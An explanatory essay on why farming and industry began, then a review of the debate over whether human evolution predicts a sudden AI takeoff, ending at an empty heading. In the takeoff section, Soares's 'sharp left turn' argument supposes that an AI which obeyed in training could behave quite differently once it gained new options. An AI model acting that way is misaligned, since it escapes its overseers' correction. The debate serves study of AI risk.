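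During training, each copy works through different examples and calculates how every weight should change. The computers average these changes and apply the result to all the copies, so the copies stay identical and each one learns from all the examples. At 16 bits per weight, the changes to a trillion weights come to 16 trillion bits, which would take about 13,000 years to read aloud at 39 bits a second. As with speech, this number greatly overstates what the copies learn, because most weights change very little in any one round.

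Sharing of this kind works only if the copies have the same design, start from the same weights and combine their changes often. Two networks trained separately may both recognise cats using quite different weights, and averaging those weights would usually ruin both. Even copies that start out the same can drift apart. If one needs to raise a weight by 0.2 to learn its task and another needs to lower it by 0.2, the average change is zero and that part of what each learned is lost. Brains could not share knowledge this way even if surgeons could read every connection, because no two brains have the same wiring.

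Networks that differ have to learn from each other's outputs, more like people do. Hinton calls this distillation. It can convey more information than ordinary speech, because a teacher network can provide the probability it gives to every possible next word, not just the word it picks. Copies of the same model in everyday use often have to rely on outputs too, because developers usually keep a released model's weights fixed. One copy's findings on a task reach the others only as text until somebody trains a new version on them, so a team of copies can misinterpret each other's messages much as people do.

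Where weight sharing works, it improves on language in both ways listed in the table. Copies can use nearly everything the others have learned, and a new copy starts with all of it instead of spending 20 years at school. Sharing adds more when the copies have learned different things. Ten thousand copies that read the same textbook know no more than one copy that read it. If they had all read the medical books of 1900, none could have learned from them that copper pipes were destroying the vitamin in lime juice.

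## What started farming and industry

People can accumulate knowledge much faster than natural selection changes their genes, but they had almost certainly been talking for tens of thousands of years before anyone planted a field. Brains did not grow during the second jump. So neither language nor brain size explains why farming began when it did, or why industry came so much later. A change in climate, a larger population or cheap energy could explain the timing without any new mental ability. Genetic change could also explain it, but by altering how people think without enlarging their brains.

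### Farming began on several continents

Hunter-gatherers invented farming independently in at least seven places. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024) lists the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, north China, south China, the Andes, Mexico and North America. By the usual archaeological dates, farming began first in the Fertile Crescent, about 11,500 years ago, and last in Africa and North America, about 5,000 years ago. Those 6,500 years are only about 2 percent of the time since our species appeared.

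If each of the four Old World regions had been equally likely to start farming at any time in the last 50,000 years, the chance of all four starting in the 11,700 years since the ice age ended would be (11,700/50,000)^4, or about 1 in 330. (This leaves out the other three regions, which are in the Americas, because people arrived there too recently for the timing to be much evidence.) The true odds are less extreme, because people everywhere may have been slowly learning more about plants. Still, the clustering suggests a cause that affected several continents at once.

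A recent gain in intelligence is unlikely to have started farming. Even a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 22,000 years to spread through a large population. Rising seas had cut the Americas off from Asia by about 12,000 years ago, so a mutation that arose shortly before farming could not have reached both Syria and Mexico. Similar mutations would have had to arise separately in each region and spread at about the same time.

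An ability that people already had when they left Africa would avoid this problem, but something else would then have to explain the delay of nearly 40,000 years.

### Steadier years and harsher seasons

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that the climate delayed farming. The Pleistocene includes the ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period since the last one. The last ice age was dry, and the air contained less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. The climate also changed sharply over short periods. Foragers can switch to other foods when one fails, but farmers depend on a few crops, which they have to improve over many generations. A large change in climate every few decades or centuries could ruin that work.

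Once the climate settled, farming could support more people on the same land, so groups that farmed tended to outgrow groups that didn't. This is why "Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?" uses the word "mandatory". But some regions turned to plant foods thousands of years after others, so a steady climate made farming possible but didn't determine when it began.

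A warm climate was not enough to start farming. Between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, the climate was at least as warm as today's and probably fairly steady, and *Homo sapiens* already existed, yet there is no sign that anyone farmed. Perhaps people then lacked some mental ability, or perhaps they were too few and knew too little about plants. The climate explanation doesn't require a mental change at the end of the ice age, but it leaves open whether earlier people lacked the intelligence or the culture to farm.

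Matranga thinks the important change was in the seasons. Nomads can usually follow food from place to place, but if everywhere within reach is bare in winter, moving doesn't help. They have to store food and, because the stores are heavy, stay near them. People who live in one place all year can then tend and guard plants, which makes farming much easier to invent.

This would also explain why people took up farming even though the first farmers were often shorter and worse fed than foragers. For example, a forager who got 3,000 kcal a day for nine months and 1,000 for the other three would average 2,500. A villager with a full granary who got 2,200 every day would eat less over the year but be more likely to survive the winter.

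Matranga tested the idea with global climate data and the dates at which regions took up farming. People in more seasonal places were more likely to invent farming, and their neighbours adopted it faster. But farming was invented only seven times, so it is hard to rule out other explanations. The wild ancestors of wheat and barley grow well in places with a long dry season because they survive it as seeds. Strong seasons may therefore have encouraged farming by providing better plants, not by making people settle. Peoples of the Pacific coast of North America stored salmon and lived in large villages for centuries without taking up grain farming, so storing food does not always lead to farming.

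### Kremer's model of people and ideas

A growing population could also have affected many regions. In Henrich's model, a larger population is better at keeping skills. The economist Michael Kremer focused more on how many new ideas people have. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to discover however many people use it, so a larger population should produce more inventions for everyone.

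Let *p* be the population and *A* the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is

*A·p^α*

where *α* is between 0 and 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is output divided by *p*, or *A·p^(α−1)*.

Kremer then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income is above a certain minimum and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore increases the population without making people richer. Holding income at the minimum makes the population, *p*, proportional to *A^(1/(1−α))*, where *A* is the level of technology. If 1 − *α* is one-third, doubling *A* supports eight times as many people.

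Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate of *g·p*, where *g* measures inventions per person. Population grows 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology. Writing *c* for *g*/(1 − *α*) gives

*growth rate of population = c·p*

In ordinary exponential growth the rate stays the same, but here it rises with the population. A population that starts at *p₀* reaches, after *t* years,

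*p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ − c·t)*

Each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the population starts at 425 million in 1500 and grows by 0.44 percent a year for every billion people, the first doubling takes 267 years, the second 134 and the third 67. The table compares these results with the estimates Kremer used.

| Year | Model (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 425 | 425 |
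| 1600 | 523 | 545 |
| 1700 | 679 | 610 |
| 1800 | 968 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,686 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 3,040 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,078 | 5,333 |

The match is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. If the run is continued, however, it gives 26 billion people in 2026, about three times the real figure, and an infinite population in 2034. In 1960, the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and predicted, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer explains the slowdown in population growth by adding that people have fewer children once they become rich, so better technology raises incomes instead of population.

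The same value of *c* also fails for the distant past. Starting with 4 million people in 10,000 BC, it gives fewer than 5 million by AD 1, while Kremer's table has 170 million. For the population to double from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, as in the table, *c* would have to be about 16 times as large. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land may have made early growth faster. Farming was still spreading onto new land then, so population could grow quickly without many new inventions. Across all 37 periods, going back a million years, Kremer found a close relationship between population and its growth rate. But recent centuries largely determine that result, because population was so much larger then.

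### The separated landmasses

Kremer's best test compares separate populations instead of following one over time. When the ice melted, rising seas separated several groups of people who had roughly similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, the largest landmass should have advanced fastest. Kremer set *c* so that the model matched the Old World in 1500, then calculated how densely populated the other landmasses should have been.

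| Region | Area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

According to Kremer, the larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australians foraged with a wide range of tools, and Tasmanians had fewer tools. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the four surviving regions (the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania) would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order.

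That calculation treats every order as equally likely, but large landmasses have other advantages. They tend to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, for example, and more than half of Australia is desert. The model's population density for the Americas is also only about a sixth of the estimated figure, and it uses a *c* nearly eight times as large as the one that fits the years since 1500. The comparison is decent evidence that isolation and small numbers slow progress, but it can't show how much of the difference came from having fewer inventors.

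### How good are the ancient figures?

Most of Kremer's figures before 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, describes most of the atlas's national figures before 1500 as little more than guesses. The atlas gives 35 percent of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 by saying it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected.

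Kremer anticipated part of this problem, arguing that fitting figures to an exponential curve would hide the acceleration the model predicts, so it should count against the model. That is a fair defence against the charge of bias, but guessed figures still aren't evidence. Population estimates for the period before farming are even weaker. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that researchers calculate them by multiplying the area people occupied by an assumed density, so growth in these totals need not mean that technology improved.

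*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traced the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel found no statistically significant sign in the population figures up to 1700 that growth sped up as population rose. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better, and that a continuous acceleration is simpler than a series of separate growth modes like Hanson's. Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same pattern.

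David Roodman's analysis for Open Philanthropy adds random shocks to a model of accelerating growth and fits it to world output since 10,000 BC. The model follows the long trend well, but growth in the industrial era still looks unusual. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated futures. Growth was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low after 1990. Something besides a larger economy seems to have changed in the 19th century. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) keeps Kremer's loop between people and ideas but attributes much of the change to institutions, such as property rights, that let inventors keep more of the value they create.

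Population also cannot explain why industry began in Britain. In 1750, China had about 225 million people and all of Europe had 140 million. Kremer's model treats the world as one population because ideas eventually spread, so it does not predict which country will use them first.

### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Britain industrialised first because machines were profitable there. As Garfinkel summarises the argument, growing trade created a boom in English manufacturing, which raised wages. Britain also had large, accessible coal deposits. Employers therefore had an unusually strong reason to replace expensive workers with machines that ran on cheap fuel.

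A made-up example shows why the prices of labor and coal both matter. A machine saves 200 days of work a year. It costs 60 shillings a year to own, and its coal costs another 60 shillings a year near a mine or 240 far from one.

| Daily wage | Yearly profit with cheap coal | Yearly profit with expensive coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 shilling | 80 shillings | loss of 100 |
| Half a shilling | loss of 20 | loss of 200 |

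Only the employer with high wages and cheap coal should buy the machine, even if all four know how to build it. Allen calculated that the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, was profitable in Britain but not in France or India. Early steam engines wasted so much coal that they made sense mainly at coal mines. British engineers kept improving them until they used so little fuel that other countries wanted them too.

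Other historians dispute Allen's wage figures. Judy Stephenson found that his figures for London builders came from contractors' bills, which included the contractor's share, so the workers earned perhaps 20 to 30 percent less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider argue that hand spinners, mostly women and children, earned too little for high wages to have motivated the spinning jenny. Allen rejects their figures. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda accept that British workers earned more than French ones, but think they were also healthier and more skilled. If a worker costs 50 percent more and does 50 percent more work, an employer has no extra reason to buy a machine.

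Even if Allen is right about prices, they motivate people to look for an invention without giving them the knowledge to make it. The coal had always been in the ground, but the steam engine depended on the discovery that air has weight. Coal also did little for growth before the 19th century, so it cannot explain why world population was already growing faster between 1500 and 1800.

### Testing the effect of Enlightenment knowledge

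If Mokyr is right that useful knowledge kept industry growing, places with more of it should have done better once industry began. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested this in France. They estimated how many well-informed people lived in each of 193 cities, using a list of more than 7,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an 18th-century reference work that covered crafts and machines as well as philosophy.

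Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster after 1750, but Squicciarini and Voigtländer found no such link before French industrialisation began. Rich cities could afford more books, so if subscriptions only reflected a long history of success, these cities should have been growing faster already. Soldiers' heights and industrial activity, two other signs of development, followed the same pattern. Literacy was higher in more developed cities but did not predict growth, which suggests that a small number of experts mattered more than basic schooling.

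The researchers also combined British patent records with a survey of French firms from around 1840. In industries where technology was changing quickly, firms were more productive in places with more subscribers. This supports the idea that well-informed people helped firms adopt new machines.

But *Encyclopédie* subscriptions weren't randomly assigned. Subscribers may also have had money to invest or contacts abroad, and either could have become more useful once there were British machines to copy. The study is good evidence that expert knowledge helped industry spread through France, but weaker evidence that it started industry in Britain.

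Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, looked for a change in British culture by analysing the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They found that the language of science began to separate from that of religion in the mid-18th century. In a 2023 version based on 173,031 works, they had dated this separation to the late 17th century. In that version, they also found that works combining science with political economy emphasised progress more during the Enlightenment, and that works about industry did so from the 17th century.

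Moving the separation from the late 17th century to the middle of the 18th weakens the case that culture came first, because it places the separation at almost the same time as the main industrial inventions instead of several generations before them. Writers may have become more optimistic because they could see technology improving. The earlier optimism in works about industry fits Mokyr's argument better, though word counts can't show that it led to any inventions.

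### Did people's genes change?

Genes might have affected the rise of industry if selection changed how people behaved. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark used English wills to argue that around 1600 the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were too few well-paid positions for these children, so many moved down the social scale. Clark thinks they spread habits such as patience, hard work and literacy through the population, by upbringing and perhaps by genes.

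Researchers can look for the genetic part in ancient DNA. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Middle East over the last 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. They looked for gene variants that kept becoming more or less common by more than migration and chance would explain, a sign of natural selection. They found 479 places in the genome with at least a 99 percent probability of such selection, far more than earlier studies had found.

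Most differences in behaviour involve thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so the researchers also used polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. Over 10,000 years, the average polygenic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 of a modern standard deviation, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. The score for brain volume did not change significantly.

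A rise in the score predicts a smaller rise in the trait, measured in standard deviations. If the score correlated at 0.3 with test results, an increase of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would predict an increase of only 0.22 standard deviations in the results, or about 3 IQ points. The real change could have been larger if variants missing from the score also shifted, or there could have been no change at all in ancient conditions.

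Akbari and colleagues stress that nobody could have measured schooling or test scores in societies without writing, so selection must have acted on something else. The variants that raise these scores also tend to go with a lower risk of diabetes, which may be why selection favoured them. The schooling result also appeared when the researchers used effects measured in East Asians, and more weakly when they compared members of the same families. These checks make it unlikely that ancient migrations produced a false signal, but they don't identify the trait that selection favoured.

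The timing of the rise in these scores is evidence against a genetic explanation of industry. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, and the trend then moved toward zero. Suppose Clark's process favoured a trait so strongly that parents, counted once for each surviving child, averaged 0.1 standard deviations above the population. With the same correlation of 0.3, the score would rise by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or 0.72 over the 24 generations from 1200 to 1800, about as much as the intelligence score rose in 10,000 years. A change that large across the whole region should be visible, although one limited to England might not be. Clark could still be right that parents passed the trait on through upbringing.

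Genetic changes don't explain the start of farming any better, because selection in Europe and the Middle East could not have affected the people who started farming in Mexico or the Andes. Farming clearly had some effect on genes, however. Selection on genes related to immunity and inflammation became stronger in the Bronze Age, thousands of years after farming began, plausibly because people were living in larger groups and closer to animals.

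### What each explanation leaves out

| Explanation | What it explains best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier climate | Why farming began on several continents after the ice age | Why nobody farmed in the previous warm period |
| Stronger seasons | Why some regions farmed before others | Why some people stored food for centuries without farming |
| Larger population | Why growth sped up over the long run | Why industry began in Britain, and why growth rose so sharply |
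| High wages and cheap coal | Why it paid to use machines in Britain | How people knew enough to invent them |
| Enlightenment knowledge | Why invention continued and spread | How farming began, and why this knowledge grew when it did |
| Recent genetic change | Possibly some changes in behaviour in Europe and the Middle East | Why farming began in separate populations, and why industry came so late |

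Most of these explanations are compatible. A steadier climate could have allowed farming, which supported more people, who had more ideas and eventually a use for coal. None of the steps requires people to have become cleverer at the time. But they all depend on abilities people already had, since chimpanzees lived through the same change in climate and kept foraging.

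## Whether the human record predicts a sudden jump in AI

Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, yet none has ever planted a field or built an engine. Some people who study AI risk take this as a warning. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to an enormous gain in power, in a short time by the standards of evolution.
2. AI development resembles evolution in whatever way made this possible.
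3. So fairly small changes to an AI system could also lead to an enormous gain in power, in a short time.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares infer

Natural selection favoured hominins who were good at chipping hand-axes and outwitting one another, yet people with much the same brains later mastered the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear plant. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated online what this implies for AI. Yudkowsky thinks that because selection adds only a few genes at a time, a modest addition to a chimpanzee's brain must have been enough to produce a mind that can learn almost anything. He argues that if evolution found such a design by accident, AI developers could too. They could then run it on 100 times as much hardware, whereas no ape could expand its brain that way.

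In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point start to work well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, biotechnology and psychology. He calls this change a "sharp left turn". He argues that the system need not have practised its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without first being bred for rocket engineering over generations.

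Soares also expects that the system's good behaviour will not carry over. Natural selection gave people a liking for sex because it led to more descendants, but once people understood this, they invented condoms. An AI that obeyed in training might likewise behave quite differently once it had new options.

Soares argues that the human jump was sharp, citing how far people with machines outdo other animals in speed, altitude and the weight they can carry through the air. But aircraft came from the second jump, which happened without any growth in brain size, so they are poor evidence that a small change to a brain quickly brings great power.

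The human record also does not establish how fast a jump in AI would be. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or possibly an hour, because the last 10,000 years are a very short time on the scale of evolution. One rough check is to work out what share of some longer period each human jump took, then apply that share to the roughly 70 years people have worked on AI.

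| Human change | Compared with | Share | Same share of 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jump, 6 million years | 500 million years since the Cambrian period began | 1.2% | 10 months |
| Second jump, 10,000 years | 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees | 0.17% | 6 weeks |
| Second jump, 10,000 years | 500 million years since the Cambrian period began | 0.002% | 12 hours |

The human record gives no basis for choosing which row to use. The calculation also counts every year of AI research equally, although researchers did far more work in recent years than in early ones.

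### Christiano's reply: selection was not favouring technology

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepts that humans gained power abruptly but denies that AI development resembles evolution in the relevant way. How many descendants a chimpanzee leaves depends very little on inventing tools, doing science or building up culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could have gone unused for millions of years. Natural selection cannot favor a change for its later benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group.

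If a horse breeder selects only for speed, it will rise gradually over many generations, while coat colour may change abruptly because the breeder ignores it. Christiano thinks human technology was like coat colour, in that evolution was not selecting for it. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so if a simple change makes a system much more useful, they should find it early, while the system is still weak in other ways.

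Christiano therefore expects limited but useful AI to transform the economy before far more powerful AI arrives. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the usual rate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

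In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had explained why AI might not repeat the human pattern but had not shown that its progress would be smooth. An early version of an invention can have nearly all the parts of the final one but almost none of its effects. For example, no earlier cryptocurrency had both 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in the design can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to 0.999 new ones, then after 10,000 rounds the number of neutrons has fallen to about 1/22,000 of what it was. If the average is 1.001 instead, the number has grown about 22,000-fold.

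The example shows that small improvements can matter enormously near a threshold, but growth just above it starts slowly. At 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 690 rounds to double. A round lasts a fraction of a second in a nuclear pile, whereas a round of AI improvement may need months of experiments and training. So the speed of a takeoff depends on how long each round takes and how much it adds, and we can't learn either from the human record.

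Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers at about the time it can improve AI as fast as they can, rather than only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds. He would likewise expect culture to have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history that happened, and nobody can give a date.

Even Christiano's gradual takeoff could become very fast near the end. He imagined AI making research twice as fast, then doubling the speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, every later doubling would fit within a year of the first. The two men disagree more about what happens before that year than about how fast progress could be during it.

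### Could developers overlook something simple?

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, splits Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that developers will continually pursue all the simple changes that would make AI much more powerful. Ngo gave the first a 50 percent chance and the second 30 percent, so if they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent. But he thought the arguments so speculative that he moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

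Selection might have failed to favor culture because language requires both a speaker and a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies. Or culture might be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. Raising the accuracy of copying from 90 to 95 percent, for example, doubles how long a skill lasts, so a small improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. In that case, selecting for usefulness would not make progress smooth, because the benefit of culture rises abruptly.

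Ngo points out that most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers choose the data and training method for a modern AI system, but they don't design its details, which training shapes in ways they understand poorly. They might train a system on whatever is easiest to measure and, much as evolution did, get an important ability as a by-product. If they find an overlooked idea late, when computing power is cheap, it could cause a larger jump than it would have earlier.

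The AI researcher Rohin Shah answered that Christiano's argument does not depend on developers being clever. Suppose a student studies physics for years and then learns abstract algebra very quickly. The student made a sudden leap in algebra, but only because algebra had not been the goal. Shah thinks even developers who searched as blindly as evolution would make steady progress if they kept choosing the more useful systems.

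Ngo replied that culture eventually raised fitness greatly, so one could equally say that evolution was bad at raising fitness. Shah then asked whether a monkey with slightly more culture would have more children. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, it often would not, because there was too little worth copying. That supports Shah's view of evolution. But it also supports Ngo's argument, because AI developers could face the same problem if an ability is worth almost nothing to customers until several others are in place. Unlike evolution, developers can plan for this and investors can fund years of unprofitable work, but that doesn't guarantee smooth progress.

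### Pope's argument from lost learning

Quintin Pope (2023) explains the human jump differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In most species, each animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits slightly different genes and starts again. Humans keep some of this learning by passing it to their children through culture.

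Pope estimates that culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution, even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. The estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth as much as one generation of selection. If each brain update instead adds one bit and each generation of selection adds 600, the most generous figure for genes given earlier, culture is still about 200 times as fast.

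Pope argues that AI training has no comparable loss to remove, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. They don't train millions of small models at length, delete them all and keep only a slight change in the design. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how GPT-4 would perform.

New models often start from scratch, but this wastes little computing power because each generation uses much more than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so recovering all of that work would be a modest gain.

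Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI systems could speed up AI research, or collect new data that teaches them new skills. He expects these to bring less abrupt gains than culture brought humans, because neither would suddenly make a billion steps of unused learning available.

The argument is stronger for what AI systems learn in training than for what they learn afterwards. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that GPT-4 does not retain something new you explain to it once you open a new conversation. This is similar to how an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Developers can recover some of what is lost by saving notes or training later models on the conversations, but there may be much more to recover, depending on how often AI systems learn something new in use.

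Readers of Pope's post raised a similar question about models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because each chain resembles a lifetime of learning that the model then loses. One reply was that training can reinforce useful steps in the reasoning, while an animal's genes cannot record what it saw.

### Why did the second jump come so late?

Pope's explanation fits the first jump better than the second. If Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture is right, people had been building up knowledge for nearly 600,000 years before anyone farmed. In a later exchange, Pope said that unused learning was necessary for the human jump but not sufficient.

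Someone who shares Pope's view could answer that writing and printing further reduced the loss of knowledge between generations. If so, people reduced this loss in several steps over hundreds of thousands of years, and some of the later steps still had large effects. AI could also have steps left, even though its training already preserves most of what it learns.

Kulveit also argues that humans were not the first to pass on what they learned. Many animals learn from their parents by imitation, and beavers leave dams for later generations. If it were enough for learning to outlast the individual, other species should have built civilisations too. Pope replied that these methods have reached their limits, so they give each generation the same head start, and that only human culture keeps growing.

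Kulveit thinks the limit was elsewhere, perhaps in the lack of something like language. About 10 percent of the neurons in two parts of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it watches another make the same movement. To Kulveit this suggests that monkeys could learn far more from one another than they do. Just as a modem sends more information down an old telephone line, language makes better use of abilities that are already there.

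If human success came from passing on more information, AI progress may be gradual, and AI has already had most of the benefit. If it came from finding one short, crucial invention, the gain could have been sudden. Kulveit illustrates this with an imagined world in which repeating exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. People there could have been well able to teach the spell long before anyone found it.

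Other proposed causes include fire, larger groups, competition to outwit one another and selection for less aggressive people. Kulveit concludes that we don't know enough about the cause to use human evolution as strong evidence for or against a sudden jump in AI. The disagreements over brain growth and stone tools support this conclusion. The human case still shows that very large gains are possible, but without knowing what caused them, we can't say whether AI developers are about to repeat them.

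### Byrnes on AI that learns more like a brain

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He thinks it is more accurate to compare the genome to a program's code and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. He still expects AI to make something like the human jump, because he thinks Pope left out part of what makes people powerful.

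According to Byrnes, progress requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's argument covers only the sharing. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. They can tell which ideas make sense, and they get better at judging this as they work.

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that the AI systems then available to the public could not do all of this to any significant degree. They could drop a bad idea during a conversation but could not permanently correct their stored knowledge. He expects a better learning method, perhaps one closer to the brain's, to remove this limit. His best guess is that the change would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

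He also noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. It has since proved several, which weakens the case that AI needs a new design to go far beyond what people know. But mathematics suits today's methods, because a program can check whether a formal proof is correct. Byrnes's argument depends more on fields such as law and military strategy, where no program can reliably check an answer.

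Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that the human jump was not a one-time event. A designer called Ev made humans 100,000 years ago, left them alone and came back today. Contraception, video games and ice cream would astonish her. Byrnes is confident that she would be even more astonished if she left for another 100,000 years, because people would have gone on inventing things. The story counters the claim that culture's effects are over, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of change, since Ev was away for so long. Byrnes accepts that AI developers can watch their systems much more closely than Ev watched humans.

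### Vinding on the chimpanzee comparison

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that most of the gain came from culture rather than changes to the brain, because the great differences in science and technology arose between early humans and people today. He concludes that a cleverer machine would not, on its own, leave humans behind the way humans left chimpanzees behind. He also thinks that going from no physics to modern physics, or from no written records to libraries, can happen only once, and that later improvements will be smaller.

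This describes the second jump well, but it doesn't show that later gains must be small. Someone in 1750 could have said that after Newton, physics had only details left to fill in, even though people had yet to discover how to generate electric power or what atoms are made of.

Vinding also disputes the idea that Einstein was only slightly smarter than an ordinary person but far below the best possible mind. In chess, a beginner has a rating of about 300. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, reached 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. By that estimate, Carlsen was much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion, and their computing power grew about a million-fold in that time.

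Chess may exaggerate the point, because a player can do no better than draw against a perfect defence, which limits how high ratings can go. Science has no obvious limit of this kind. AI can also cross the human range quickly, as AlphaGo Zero did in three days, though researchers had spent years developing the methods it used.

### What progress since 2023 favours

The views lead to different expectations about the years before AI far surpasses people.

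| Who | Premise rejected | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Neither | A sudden jump, with weaker systems having little effect on the economy first |
| Christiano and Shah | That AI development resembles evolution | Useful weaker systems first, with growing effects |
| Ngo | Neither outright, but doubts Christiano's reply | Possible jumps when developers find something they had overlooked |
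| Pope | That AI development resembles evolution | No repeat of the human jump, though AI could speed up its own development |
| Kulveit | Neither outright, but denies that we understand the cause well enough | No firm prediction |
| Byrnes | That evolution is a good model of AI training | A jump over perhaps a couple of years, after a change in how AI learns |
| Vinding | That changes to the brain produced most of the gain | Growth across the whole economy, with no single system leaping ahead |

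AI improved very quickly from 2023 to 2026, but through a long series of releases. Systems with serious weaknesses became useful for programming and later for mathematical research. Ngo had suggested one reason to expect this: people can do the parts of a job that an AI does badly, whereas an animal has to do everything itself to survive.

This record favours Christiano's account of how AI abilities would grow. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level and expected further jumps. Christiano thought it was not yet useful, and predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming. He also predicted a huge rise in AI investment, including a rush to make more chips, before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky said his own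 view seemed to all but rule this out. The investment boom since then looks much more like Christiano's forecast.

The same record is weaker evidence against a future jump. Brains and stone tools changed slowly for most of the first jump, and their pace would not have shown that farming and industry were coming. If Byrnes is right that the important change is a new way of learning, steady gains from existing methods cannot show how fast AI would improve after that change. Yudkowsky's most confident predictions were also about AI well above the human level, so progress so far only partly tests them.

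Yudkowsky's forecast for the economy has been closer so far. He expected laws, bureaucracy and slow adoption to keep world output near its usual trend until a takeoff was under way, while Christiano expected weaker AI to raise growth substantially first. World output is not close to doubling in four years. If AI far beyond the human level arrived in the next year or two and then doubled output within a year, that would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if each model had been only somewhat better than the last.

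## How AI systems compare in size, shared knowledge and method

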